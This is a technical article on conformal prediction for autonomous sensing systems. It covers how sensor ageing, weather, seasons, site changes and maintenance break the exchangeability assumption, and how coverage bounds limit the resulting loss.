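# Non-stationarity and exchangeability violations in deployed autonomous sensing systems

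## What conformal prediction promises and what it assumes

An autonomous sensing system measures its surroundings and acts on the measurements, or passes them on, without a person checking each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, and unattended instruments such as river gauges and wildlife cameras. Many of these systems feed the raw measurements to a learned model, which makes errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding those errors. It uses the model's past errors on held-out data to build a prediction region, a set of outcomes (such as a range of distances) that contains the true outcome with a stated probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the idea to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, and credits the split version, which needs less computation and is more common in practice,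 to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002.

Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the model and makes only a weak assumption about the data, that they are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that the order of the data carries no information. In the field, the order is often informative because sensors age, seasons change, and robots move to buildings where nobody calibrated them. Data whose distribution changes over time are non-stationary, and non-stationary data are never exchangeable.

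### From sensor to decision

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain from sensor to decision in a few equations. At time step k the vehicle has a state x_k, such as its position and speed. A sensor produces a measurement z_k = p(x_k), such as a camera image. A neural network turns the measurement into an estimate y_k = g(x_k) + v_k, where g(x_k) is the quantity the controller needs (for example, a car's lateral position in its lane) and v_k is the network's error. The controller chooses an action u_k = h(y_k), and the vehicle moves to its next state, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k).

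Engineers usually know f and h well, but they have no good equation for p, because real sensing includes effects such as reflected lidar rays that simple physical models miss. Writing the chain this way puts all of that difficulty into the term v_k. If the size of v_k never exceeds a known number b, an engineer can compute every state the vehicle might reach over the next T steps and check that none is unsafe, without modelling the camera. Without such a bound, the engineer can't tell whether an estimated distance of 30 cm from the lane edge is enough.

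A true worst-case bound is hard to justify, and Geng and colleagues point to earlier verification work that relied on a hand-picked noise bound and so could offer no formal guarantee. Conformal prediction instead computes the bound from recorded errors and attaches a probability to it. Roboticists now use it at several stages. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies it to the obstacle shapes that a robot infers from its sensors, and *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) applies it to simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot builds a map while locating itself on it.

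### The procedure

Split conformal prediction has five steps. The target coverage is 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means the prediction region should contain the true value 90% of the time.

1. Fit a model f̂ on training data and freeze it.
2. Collect n further examples (X_i, Y_i), each an input with its true outcome, that played no part in the training. These are the calibration data.
3. Give each example a score that is large when the outcome fits the prediction badly. The usual choice is the absolute error, S_i = |Y_i − f̂(X_i)|.
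4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. For a new input X_{n+1}, return every outcome whose score is at or below q̂. With absolute errors this is the interval f̂(X_{n+1}) ± q̂.

Suppose a technician places a robot's range sensor at 99 surveyed distances and records how far each reading is from the true distance. With α = 0.1, the rule gives k = ⌈0.9 × 100⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 4 cm, every later reading gets a margin of 4 cm on either side, and a reading of 3.20 m becomes the interval from 3.16 m to 3.24 m.

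The n + 1 in the rule matters in small samples. With 10 errors, the plain 90% point is the 9th smallest, which would cover a new reading only 9 times in 11, or about 82%, so the rule uses the 10th. With 8 errors, the threshold would be the 9th smallest, which does not exist. By convention it is then infinite, and the region contains every possible distance. A target of 99% needs at least 99 calibration errors, with the largest of them as the threshold, and a target of 99.9% needs 999. A short calibration session therefore cannot provide high confidence, however much computing power is available.

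Using the absolute error as the score gives the same margin everywhere, which suits a range sensor poorly if its noise grows with distance. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise, |y − f̂(x)|/σ̂(x), gives a region that widens where the estimated noise is higher. Both scores have the same coverage guarantee, but their regions differ in usefulness, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the single most important decision in using the method.

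### Why the threshold works

For the proof, we rank the new score S_{n+1} together with the n calibration scores from smallest to largest, assuming that no two scores are equal. If the scores are exchangeable, the new one has probability 1/(n + 1) of holding each rank from 1 to n + 1.

The region contains the true outcome exactly when S_{n+1} is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, in other words when its rank is k or lower. There are k such ranks, and therefore

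P(the region contains Y_{n+1}) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For the range sensor, the coverage is 90/100, exactly the target. Without ties, coverage can exceed the target by at most 1/(n + 1), and ties can only raise the coverage.

The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, the shape of the error distribution or a large sample. A poor model makes the intervals wider but doesn't reduce coverage. The calibration data do need to be separate from the training data, because a model tends to fit its training examples too closely. Its errors on those examples would be too small, which would make the threshold too small.

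The training data need not resemble the deployment data. A team can train its model in simulation, or on recordings from a different vehicle, and still have valid coverage, provided that the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable with each other once the model is fixed. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey of the method for autonomous systems, list the shift from training to deployment among the reasons why learned components are fragile and need guarantees. The basic method protects against that shift, but not against a shift between calibration and deployment, which is the one that grows while a system is in service.

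The rank of a new score also determines its conformal p-value, which is the fraction of all n + 1 scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as it. The prediction region is the set of outcomes whose p-value exceeds α. Under exchangeability, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a run of very small ones is evidence that something has changed.

### An average over draws

The 90% is marginal coverage, which *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes as an average over the draw of both the calibration data and the test data. Coverage can therefore fall below 90% for a particular calibration set or for some kinds of test data.

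If many technicians each calibrate an identical sensor with 99 measurements of their own, their thresholds will differ slightly, and so will their long-run coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the data are i.i.d. (independent draws from one distribution) and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 6 technicians in 100 would have a threshold that covers less than 85% of later readings. With 999 measurements each, the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01. A team worried about low coverage can set a slightly higher target and accept wider regions. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee this Beta distribution.

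Averaging over test data is the more serious problem for a robot. Suppose four in five readings come from matt walls, where the 4 cm margin covers 97.5% of errors, and one in five comes from glass, where it covers only 60%. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, as promised. A robot that spends an afternoon in a glass-walled corridor has only 60% coverage during that time, even though the 90% guarantee still holds on average across all readings.

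Sensing errors do vary in this way. Geng and colleagues note that camera images blur at high speed and that lidar rays reflect when the sensor is at particular angles to its surroundings, and they compute separate bounds for separate regions of the vehicle's state. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) similarly objects that much of the earlier work in robotics applies one bound regardless of the robot's state, action or observation. Because that bound is the same on every route, a planner cannot use it to favour routes on which the robot's behaviour is more predictable.

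Coverage of 90% at every input would be better, but for continuous inputs nobody can guarantee that in a useful way without further assumptions about the data, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. When the inputs fall into a modest number of groups and each group has plenty of calibration data, a modified procedure can reach the target within each group. For a sensor, someone has to define these groups in advance and think to include one for glass.

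The guarantee also applies to only one new reading at a time. A sensor that takes ten readings a second at 90% coverage misses once a second on average. The simplest way to cover all T readings of a run together with probability 1 − α is to set each reading's error rate to α/T. For T = 100 and α = 0.1, that is 0.001 per reading, which by the arithmetic above needs at least 999 calibration examples. With exactly 999, the threshold is the largest recorded error. Geng and colleagues note that such bounds soon become too wide for planning. The alternative is to treat a whole run as one example, so the assumption has to hold between runs but not between the readings within a run.

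### Exchangeable, independent, stationary

The proof assumes that the scores are exchangeable. Neither stationarity nor independence of the data is enough by itself to guarantee this, though engineers often take exchangeability to mean one or the other.

Random variables Z_1, …, Z_m are *exchangeable* if (Z_1, …, Z_m) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) for every permutation σ of the indices. In conformal prediction, each Z_i is an input-outcome pair, and m = n + 1. If the pairs are exchangeable and the model is frozen, the scores are exchangeable too.

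The variables are *independent* if their joint distribution is the product of their individual distributions, so that learning some of the values does not change the probabilities of the others. They are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) if they also all have the same distribution.

A sequence is *stationary* if shifting it in time doesn't change its joint distribution. This means that for every block length m and delay h, (Z_1, …, Z_m) has the same joint distribution as (Z_{1+h}, …, Z_{m+h}).

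Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, because its joint distribution is a product of identical marginals and so does not depend on their order. Every exchangeable sequence is stationary, because any m of its members have the same joint distribution as any other m. The converses are false, as some sensing examples show.

*Draws without replacement are exchangeable but not independent.* Suppose a box holds two near targets and two far ones, and the technician draws them at random without replacement. The first is near with probability 1/2. If it is near, the second is near with probability 1/3, so the draws are dependent. But near-then-far and far-then-near each have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Conformal coverage holds here as it does for i.i.d. data.

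When a team splits a year of recordings at random into calibration and test sets, it is drawing without replacement from a finite set, which makes the data exchangeable however much the sensor drifted during that year. Average coverage in such a test will be near 90%, but that is weak evidence about coverage next month, when all the calibration data will be older than the new data. Splitting the recordings by date is a fairer test because it preserves that order.

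*A steady, autocorrelated signal is stationary but not exchangeable.* Suppose that the error of a range sensor wanders slowly about a fixed mean, so that the correlation between errors h steps apart is 0.9^h. The process is stationary because any stretch of it looks statistically like any other stretch of the same length. But exchangeability requires every pair of errors to have the same joint distribution, however far apart they are, and here the correlation falls from 0.9 between successive errors to about 0.35 between errors ten steps apart. The effect of this autocorrelation on coverage is separate from that of drift, and sometimes milder.

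*Independent readings from an ageing sensor are neither exchangeable nor stationary.* Suppose the errors are independent, but their spread grows by 1% each week. The last reading then comes from a wider distribution than the first, so it is more likely than the others to have a high rank. The proof relies on that rank being uniformly distributed, so it no longer applies.

| Data | Independent | Exchangeable | Stationary |
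|---|---|---|---|
| Independent readings, unchanging sensor and scene | yes | yes | yes |
| Targets drawn without replacement | no | yes | yes |
| Autocorrelated error about a fixed mean | no | no | yes |
| Independent readings, ageing sensor | yes | no | no |

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between independent data whose distribution drifts and data that depend on one another across space or time. Data from a deployed robot will often have both problems. The paper also defines the *coverage gap* as the target coverage, 1 − α, minus the coverage achieved.

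Relating a coverage gap to the change that caused it requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. For example, if a range sensor errs by more than 4 cm in 10% of readings when new and in 25% when old, the probabilities of that event differ by 0.15. The distance is therefore at least 0.15, and it may be larger because the probabilities of some other event may differ more. With the threshold fixed at 4 cm, the old sensor's coverage gap is 15 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the distance, because coverage is the probability of an event, namely that the error is at most 4 cm.

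### Names for what changes

*Drift* is any change over time in the distribution of the data, gradual or sudden. The literature classifies drift by which part of the distribution changes. The distribution of a pair (X, Y) has two parts, the distribution of the input X and the distribution of the outcome Y given X.

In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose the robot with the range sensor moves from offices with matt walls to a building with more glass. The relation between echo and distance is unchanged, but difficult echoes are more common. If half the readings come from glass, and coverage on each surface stays as in the example above, overall coverage drops from 90% to about 79%. A shift towards matt walls would raise it. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis from patient records.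 A shift towards younger patients does no harm, because they are well represented in the data and easier to predict, but a shift towards patients much older than those in the data is harmful.

In a *concept shift*, the relation between input and outcome changes. For example, if someone knocks the sensor's mount back by 5 cm, every echo from then on corresponds to a different true distance from the robot's bumper, though the inputs may look normal. In the sepsis example, a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children would change the risk for the same patients.

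In a *label shift*, by contrast, the frequencies of the outcomes change, but each outcome still produces the same kind of input. For example, a wildlife camera sees more deer in autumn than in spring, but the deer look the same in its images. The term is common in classification, where the outcome is one of a few categories.

A *changepoint* is a moment at which the distribution changes abruptly. For example, when a stone chips a lidar's window, the readings before and after the impact come from different distributions, each of which may be steady. The term describes the timing of a change, so it can apply to any of the shifts above.

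Whether a change counts as a covariate shift or a concept shift depends partly on what the designer chose to record. An ultrasonic sensor calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, and sound travels more slowly in cold air. If the model receives only the echo time, a frost causes a concept shift, because the same echo time now means a shorter distance. If the model also receives the air temperature, the frost causes a covariate shift, because the relation between distance, echo time and temperature has not changed and cold inputs are just rare in the calibration data. The covariate shift is the easier problem because a team can detect it without knowing any true distances.

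## How sensors and their surroundings change during deployment

Cold air alters an ultrasonic sensor's readings without changing the sensor. An instrument can also wear out while its surroundings stay the same, and in the field both usually happen together. Changes in the instrument are clearest in gas sensors, because several groups have run arrays of them for a year or more, repeatedly exposed them to the same gases, and published the records.

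### Ageing and contamination

Most of these arrays use metal-oxide sensors, which are cheap and change their electrical resistance when a gas reacts with their surface. Each sensor responds to many gases, so an instrument combines several types, and a trained model identifies the gas from the pattern of responses. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi et al., 2021) describes two processes that alter this pattern: ageing, in which the sensor's surface slowly reorganises, and poisoning, in which gases from earlier measurements or other contaminants bind to the surface, sometimes permanently. Humidity, temperature and pressure also affect the response.

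Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, measured how fast sensors drift. From February 2024 they ran a commercial instrument with 62 sensors for 12 months, testing the same three substances on 39 days in a chamber with controlled humidity. Before each sample they recorded the baseline, which is the resistance in clean air. Its standard deviation was 0.4% to 1.2% of the mean within a day, depending on the sensor, and 26% to 41% over the year. The two figures were almost uncorrelated across sensors (r = −0.08), so a sensor that was steady for a day was no more likely to be steady for the year. A one-day calibration session therefore gives a technician very little idea of how long its results will stay valid.

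A longer record, from the University of California San Diego, holds 13,910 measurements of six gases by 16 sensors, taken over 36 months and divided into ten consecutive batches. (The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the data, dates the start to January 2007. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, give January 2008, which fits a 36-month span better.) Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, trained seven kinds of classifier on a random half of the first ten months, then tested them on the other half and on the remaining 26 months. Accuracy fell steeply over the later months for all seven. The models' stated confidence also stopped matching their accuracy, and the size of the mismatch varied more between training runs. Random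 forests, which average many decision trees, had the smallest mismatch, and their confidence fell visibly along with their accuracy. With the other models, low confidence was not a dependable warning of falling accuracy.

More recently, Kim and colleagues measured the loss by training a small neural network, meant for drones and wearable detectors, on the first batch only. It correctly identified 92.6% of held-out samples from that batch but averaged 38.7% on the nine later batches, where guessing at random among six gases would get about 17%. They had already subtracted each sensor's median within each batch, so a simple baseline offset cannot fully explain the drop. Neither study computed conformal coverage. But a classifier with 92.6% accuracy can reach 90% coverage with prediction regions that mostly contain a single gas, so with a threshold set on the first batch, coverage would probably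 have fallen about as far as accuracy did.

Readings from the old sensors still distinguished the gases. *Signal Conditioning for Learning in the Wild* (2019) had earlier trained a new network on the seventh batch, recorded after the same sensors had degraded for 21 months, and reached 91.1% accuracy using ten labeled examples of each gas, or 1.7% of the batch. Kim and colleagues also got better results with labels. Retraining on all earlier batches before testing on each new one gave an average accuracy of 89%, whereas adapting the first-batch network to new readings without labels gave 37.5%, no better than not adapting it. This drift is therefore mainly a concept shift, in which the patterns moved and the network needed labels to learn which pattern now belonged to which gas.

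Newer hardware also drifts. *LDAC-Net* (2026) reports results on the year-long record that Wörner and colleagues made. Four standard networks working on the raw signals reached between 43% and 59% accuracy, and the paper's own network, which is designed to resist drift, reached 71%. Some of the errors would also occur on fresh sensors, so drift does not explain the whole shortfall. *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems*, a review of the field, concludes that ageing, poisoning and changes in temperature and humidity can make a gas-recognition model obsolete within months.

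### When drift makes a model look better

Drift can also inflate a test result. A second well-known dataset, also from San Diego, contains 18,000 measurements of ten gases by 72 sensors in a wind tunnel over 16 months. Dennler and colleagues recovered the time of each measurement from the file names and found that the experimenters had presented the gases in blocks, often weeks apart. The baseline drifted over the same months, so each gas had its own typical baseline.

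A simple linear classifier was trained on a random 80% of the trials and tested on the rest, using only a tenth of a second of signal at a time. Although the gas entered the tunnel 20 seconds into each trial, the classifier named it correctly in 94.3% of trials from the first tenth of a second. It had learned to recognise the date of the trial, which predicted the gas.

The usual correction is to subtract each sensor's starting value. This brought accuracy at the start of a trial down to chance, but after 5 seconds, before the gas was released, accuracy was again clearly above chance because the drift within a trial also differed between blocks. Dennler and colleagues then kept only three gases that the experimenters had measured close together in time, and left out the sensors that drifted most. With the same correction, accuracy on this subset stayed near the chance level of 33% until the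 release and then rose to slightly over 60%. At least 17 publications had used the full dataset to compare classifiers, and their reported accuracies are very likely too high.

The random split was the problem because it put data from the same blocks in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could use drift to identify the gas. In deployment, the baseline for the next gas would not match that of any earlier block. Randomising the order of the gases would have prevented the classifier from using drift this way. Wörner and colleagues used the same order on every day of measurement, which prevents slow drift across days from correlating with the substance, but drift within a day can still correlate with it.

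In the wind tunnel, sensors near the centre line, where the gas was most concentrated, drifted most, which suggests that they drift because exposure to the gas degrades them. If so, two identical sensors will age differently when one hangs closer to the source or a robot carries it there.

### Rain, fog and darkness

Weather can change a vehicle's measurements within minutes, and it affects each type of sensor differently. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected pulses of laser light. Particles in the air send some pulses back too early and scatter others so that they never return (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023, *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*). Radar uses radio waves, which are far longer than light waves and pass through fog with little loss.

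Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, compared radar, lidar and a camera in an indoor test hall. A car drove towards the sensors from 20 m away in dry air, in rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 m. They repeated the runs in darkness.

- *Lidar* returned about 14,000 points from the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. Fog around the sensor produced a ring of false points close to it and kept the light from reaching the ground further away.
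- *Radar* detected the car in every condition, with the fewest points in heavy rain. It also picked up the raindrops, out to about 5 m in the lighter rain and 11 m in the heavier.
- *Camera* images went to a standard object detector. In daytime fog, its confidence that there was a car came near the dry-weather level only when the car was close. In darkness it often missed the car altogether, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes.

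The foggy images had the highest contrast, so a monitor that scored image quality by contrast would have rated them best. The missed car also points to a limit of prediction regions, since a margin of error on the distance to each detected object doesn't protect against objects the system fails to detect.

*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements of a pedestrian dummy in the same hall with a physical model of how much signal the weather absorbs or scatters. The values in the table come from applying the paper's standard formulas and coefficients, in decibels per kilometre, to a one-way path of 20 m.

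| Condition | Radar power remaining after 20 m | Lidar power remaining after 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, 98 mm per hour | 87% | 90% |
| Fog, 20 m visibility | 97% | 2% |

When Weihmayr and colleagues fitted the model to their measurements, they reduced the lidar's fog attenuation to a fifth of the standard value. At that value, the lidar would retain 47% of the power instead of 2%, but it would still lose much more than the radar.

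In the rain row, lidar does slightly better than radar, yet Sezgin and colleagues found that rain harmed lidar far more. Both results can be right because neither signal loses much to the air over 20 m, so other effects of rain can matter more. Sezgin and colleagues attribute the missing ground points to puddles, which deflect the light. Weihmayr and colleagues list droplets on the sensor and changes in the target's reflectivity among the effects that a pure attenuation model leaves out. A simulation that only dims the signal would therefore underestimate how much rain degrades lidar.

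These conditions are severe. Even the 16 mm per hour that Sezgin and colleagues call light rain already counts as heavy, according to Weihmayr and colleagues. Dreissig and colleagues caution that lidar data do not degrade in proportion to the rain rate and that a test hall doesn't reproduce a real road, so interpolating from these figures to ordinary drizzle is unreliable. Most lidars operate at a wavelength of 905 nm, but models at 1,550 nm appear to do better in heavy fog because they can emit more power, so two vehicles on the same road can undergo different shifts.

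### Seasons, sites and unfamiliar objects

Seasonal change is slower than changes in the weather but can still make a calibration inaccurate within weeks. D'Elia, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Drift Mitigation in Low-Cost Air Quality Monitoring Networks*, placed four low-cost nitrogen dioxide monitors beside an official station in Portici, near Naples, from 2 January to 2 March 2020. One broke, and for each of the other three they fitted a formula that converts the electrical signals, temperature and humidity into a concentration. A check on the distributions of temperature and nitrogen dioxide raised two alarms, the first near the end of week four. The formulas met the European limit of 25% relative uncertainty for indicative measurements until then, but failed it from week five. D'Elia and colleagues name the season, the weather, human activity and ageing as possible causes,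 but the campaign was too short to separate their effects.

Seasons repeat, so data from one January may be useful the next, provided that the sensor has not aged too much in between. Day and night also repeat, and a system with calibration data from both can treat them as separate groups.

A move to a new site is usually abrupt and lasting. Jourdan and colleagues list changes in factory layout and machine placement among the sources of drift in manufacturing, along with new product configurations, new materials and differences between operators. The move is only a covariate shift if the model's inputs describe everything relevant about the site, and often they don't. For example, a camera over a conveyor belt may record the same image for two parts made of different alloys. If the new factory uses the second alloy, the same image corresponds to a different weight.

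New kinds of object cause a classification failure that is harder to fix. Suppose a wildlife camera's model is trained to recognize ten species and an eleventh moves into the valley. The model's prediction regions can include only the original ten, so coverage for the new species is zero at any threshold. Reweighting the old data cannot help because they contain no examples of the new species.

### Updates, replacements and jamming

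Maintenance also causes sudden changes, although the team knows when they happen. When a technician recalibrates a range sensor to remove a 3 cm bias, the errors stored before the visit no longer represent the sensor's current errors. A threshold based on those old errors will probably be too high, though it may be too low if the technician makes a mistake.

Replacing a sensing unit with an identical model may change the readings. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?* (2026) uses a dataset from five gas-sensing units of the same design, each with eight sensors and exposed to the same four gases. Differences in hardware and in the days of recording still produced shifts particular to each unit. The dataset does not separate those two causes, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of replacing a unit alone.

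Updating the model changes every score but not the sensor data. If the team has kept the raw calibration inputs and the true outcomes, it can run the new model on them and compute a new threshold the same day, as long as none of those examples were used to train the update. Updating the sensor's firmware changes the raw readings, so the stored inputs no longer match what the sensor produces, and the team needs new measurements to recalibrate.

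Jamming drowns a signal in noise, for example by transmitting on satellite navigation frequencies. In spoofing, the attacker sends a convincing false signal. Both can start and stop within seconds. Unlike ageing or weather, an attacker can look for the system's weak points, so how far readings drifted in past years does not limit how far an attacker can shift the readings. Spoofing is the hardest case to notice from the inputs alone, because the false signal is meant to look ordinary.

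### Telling the instrument from its surroundings

An error that grows in winter may come from a failing sensor or from the effect of cold on a working one. The two causes need different remedies, and *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?* (Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering, 2024) shows how easily they are confused. It uses data from 12 of 18 low-cost carbon dioxide sensors that stood beside a high-accuracy instrument in Dübendorf, Switzerland, from 2017 to 2019. The records from the other six were too incomplete to use.

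Each sensor shines infrared light through the air and measures how much arrives. Let x_I be this signal, x_T the temperature and y the true concentration. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(x_I, x_T, y) = p(x_T, y) × p(x_I | x_T, y)

Yang and colleagues define environmental variation as a change in which temperatures and concentrations occur at the site. They define instrumental drift as a change in the signal that the sensor produces at a given temperature and concentration.

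A sensor's average error depends on both the instrument and its surroundings. To isolate changes in the instrument, researchers resampled each month's data to hold the surroundings fixed. They drew 500 measurements per month, weighted so that temperatures were spread evenly between 0 and 20 °C and concentrations between 400 and 500 parts per million (ppm). Any change in error between these monthly samples should then come from the sensor.

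The resampled error was close to the ordinary error for most of the year, but the two differed more in the two winters. Yang and colleagues found the largest monthly difference for each of the 12 sensors, and these averaged 23.2 ppm. An operator who looked only at the ordinary error could have attributed a discrepancy of that size to the sensor. Recalibrating it for the extreme cold might then have made it less accurate in normal weather. The 12 sensors also drifted in clearly different ways, so a correction derived from one would not suit the others.

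The method is hard to use in the field because it requires the true concentration, and few deployed sensors have a reference instrument next to them. It also requires enough readings in the chosen temperature range. In a very cold month, few readings are taken above 0 °C, so the 500 draws repeat a small number of them. The estimate is therefore least reliable in the cold season, when it matters most.

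Whether a change counts as instrumental drift or environmental variation depends on the model's inputs, as with the ultrasonic sensor in cold air. Humidity affects the infrared signal, but these sensors' conversion formula did not include it, so its effect counts as instrumental drift.

Nor does the split coincide with the one between covariate shift and concept shift. The model works backwards from signal to concentration, and by Bayes' rule

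p(y | x_I, x_T) ∝ p(x_I | x_T, y) × p(y | x_T)

The last term depends on the surroundings. If a busy road opens beside the station and high concentrations become more common at every temperature, an ambiguous signal becomes more likely to indicate a high concentration. The relation between input and outcome has then changed, even though the sensor still works properly. This effect is larger for noisier sensors.

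### Sorting the sources

The table sorts the sources of change by how abruptly each change begins, whether it is temporary, and what kind of shift it is. It assumes that the model receives only the sensor's readings, without extra inputs such as temperature.

| Source | Arrival | Duration | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | gradual, over months | permanent | mainly concept |
| Poisoning or dirt | gradual or sudden | permanent, or until cleaning or recovery | mainly concept |
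| Recalibration, new unit, new firmware | sudden | permanent | concept, often both |
| New model version | sudden | permanent | neither: the scores change, the data do not |
| Rain and fog | minutes | recurring | both |
| Night | gradual, over dusk | recurring daily | covariate, or both if detail disappears |
| Season | gradual, over weeks | recurring yearly | both |
| New site | sudden | usually permanent | covariate, often both |
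| New kind of object | sudden or gradual | usually permanent | both |
| Jamming or spoofing | sudden | until the attack ends | both |

Fog causes both covariate shift and concept shift because it makes unusual inputs common and changes what they indicate about the scene. In dry air, a lidar scan with few points beyond 10 m suggests open space. In fog, the same scan may come from a scene with a car in it. Adding a visibility reading to the inputs would turn much of the concept shift into covariate shift, but the system would still be uncertain whether a car was there, because too little light would return from the car to detect it.

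## How much coverage drift costs and how discounting old data limits the loss

The gas-sensor studies measured how much accuracy the models lost to drift, but not how much coverage they lost. If the distribution of a sensor's errors is known before and after a change, a short calculation gives the lost coverage.

Suppose the range sensor's errors are normal with mean zero and the calibration set is large. A normal variable stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so a 4 cm threshold with 90% coverage implies a standard deviation of about 2.43 cm. If the sensor ages until the standard deviation doubles to 4.86 cm, the stored 4 cm threshold is only 0.82 standard deviations, and coverage falls to 59%, a gap of 31 percentage points. Restoring 90% coverage would take a threshold of 8 cm.

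If the spread halves instead, 4 cm is 3.29 standard deviations and coverage rises to 99.9%. Drift that makes errors smaller doesn't reduce coverage, but here it leaves the intervals twice as wide as they need to be. A robot using them may avoid a doorway that it could pass through safely.

Barber and colleagues prove a bound on the coverage gap that holds for any sequence of data, whatever its distribution or dependence structure. The bound is useful for deployed sensors because few engineers know the error distribution of a sensor that has been in the field for a year.

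### The swapping bound

Let S = (S_1, …, S_{n+1}) be the n calibration scores followed by the new score, and let S^i be the same sequence with the new score and the i-th calibration score swapped. If the scores are exchangeable, S and S^i have the same distribution. Otherwise, the total variation distance d_TV(S, S^i) measures how much the swap changes the distribution.

The bound also allows some calibration examples to count for more than others. Each has a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the new example has weight 1. Dividing by the total gives each calibration example a share:

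w̃_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1)

The threshold is the smallest value q for which the calibration scores at or below q have a combined share of at least 1 − α. The new example keeps its own share, which the procedure treats as an infinite score. This does the work of the n + 1 in the ordinary rule. The result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d_TV(S, S^i), summing over i = 1, …, n.

The coverage gap is at most the weighted average of the swap distances. When every weight is 1, the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction, so the bound also limits the coverage lost by a system that does not try to handle drift. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights.

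The proof has four steps.

1. In any list of n + 1 scores, call a position *strange* if its score exceeds the weighted (1 − α) quantile of the list. By the definition of a quantile, the strange positions have a combined share of at most α.
2. Draw a position K at random, without looking at the scores, giving each position a probability equal to its share. The probability that K is strange in S is then at most α.
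3. Swap the new score into position K. If the prediction region misses the true outcome, K is strange in the swapped list S^K. This is because the new score exceeded a threshold computed with some share at infinity. The swapped list has nothing at infinity, so its quantile is the same or lower, and the new score exceeds that too. (The step requires that no calibration example outweighs the new one.)
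4. For each i, "position i is strange" is an event, so its probabilities under S^i and S differ by at most d_TV(S, S^i). Averaging over the draw of K, the probability of a miss is at most α plus the weighted sum of the distances.

### The bound for the ageing sensor

To apply this to the range sensor, an engineer needs the swap distance. For independent scores, Barber and colleagues bound it by 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th score and the new one. One can draw a value from each distribution so that the two values agree with probability 1 − d. A swap alters two positions, so both agree with probability (1 − d)², and at least one differs with probability 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d².

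When the spread doubles, the old and new error density curves cross at 3.3 cm, so the event that best separates old errors from new ones is an error below 3.3 cm. Its probability falls from 82.6% to 50.3%, so d is about 0.32. The lemma gives 2 × 0.32 − 0.32², or about 0.54. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 36%, while the sensor's actual coverage is 59%.

Part of the slack comes from the lemma, because the exact swap distance for these normal errors is about 0.41. The rest comes from the generality of the theorem. In this example, all the calibration errors share one distribution and the new reading is independent of them, so the gap can't exceed d, which is 0.32 and very close to the true loss of 0.31. This argument fails when the calibration scores have different distributions or depend on one another, which is usual in field data.

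The bound also does not depend on the direction of the change. Halving the spread gives the same distances as doubling it, and so the same bound of 0.54, even though halving loses no coverage. Barber and colleagues also prove an upper limit: if no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds the target by less than the new example's share plus the same weighted sum. Small distances thus keep coverage near the target. Whether it is above or below the target depends on whether the noise is shrinking or growing, and they note that nobody can determine this in advance without further assumptions.

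### Why only the scores matter

The distances in the bound compare sequences of scores, which can differ far less than the raw data do. A camera's images at noon may differ so much from its images at dawn that the total variation distance between them could be close to 1. If the model's errors are equally large at both times, the distance between the scores is zero and coverage doesn't suffer. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the same point about high-dimensional data in general, since the score reduces each example to a single number.

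Conversely, the inputs may look normal while every error shifts by 5 cm, as in the earlier example of the knocked mount. With the original spread of 2.4 cm and the 4 cm threshold, coverage then drops to about 34%.

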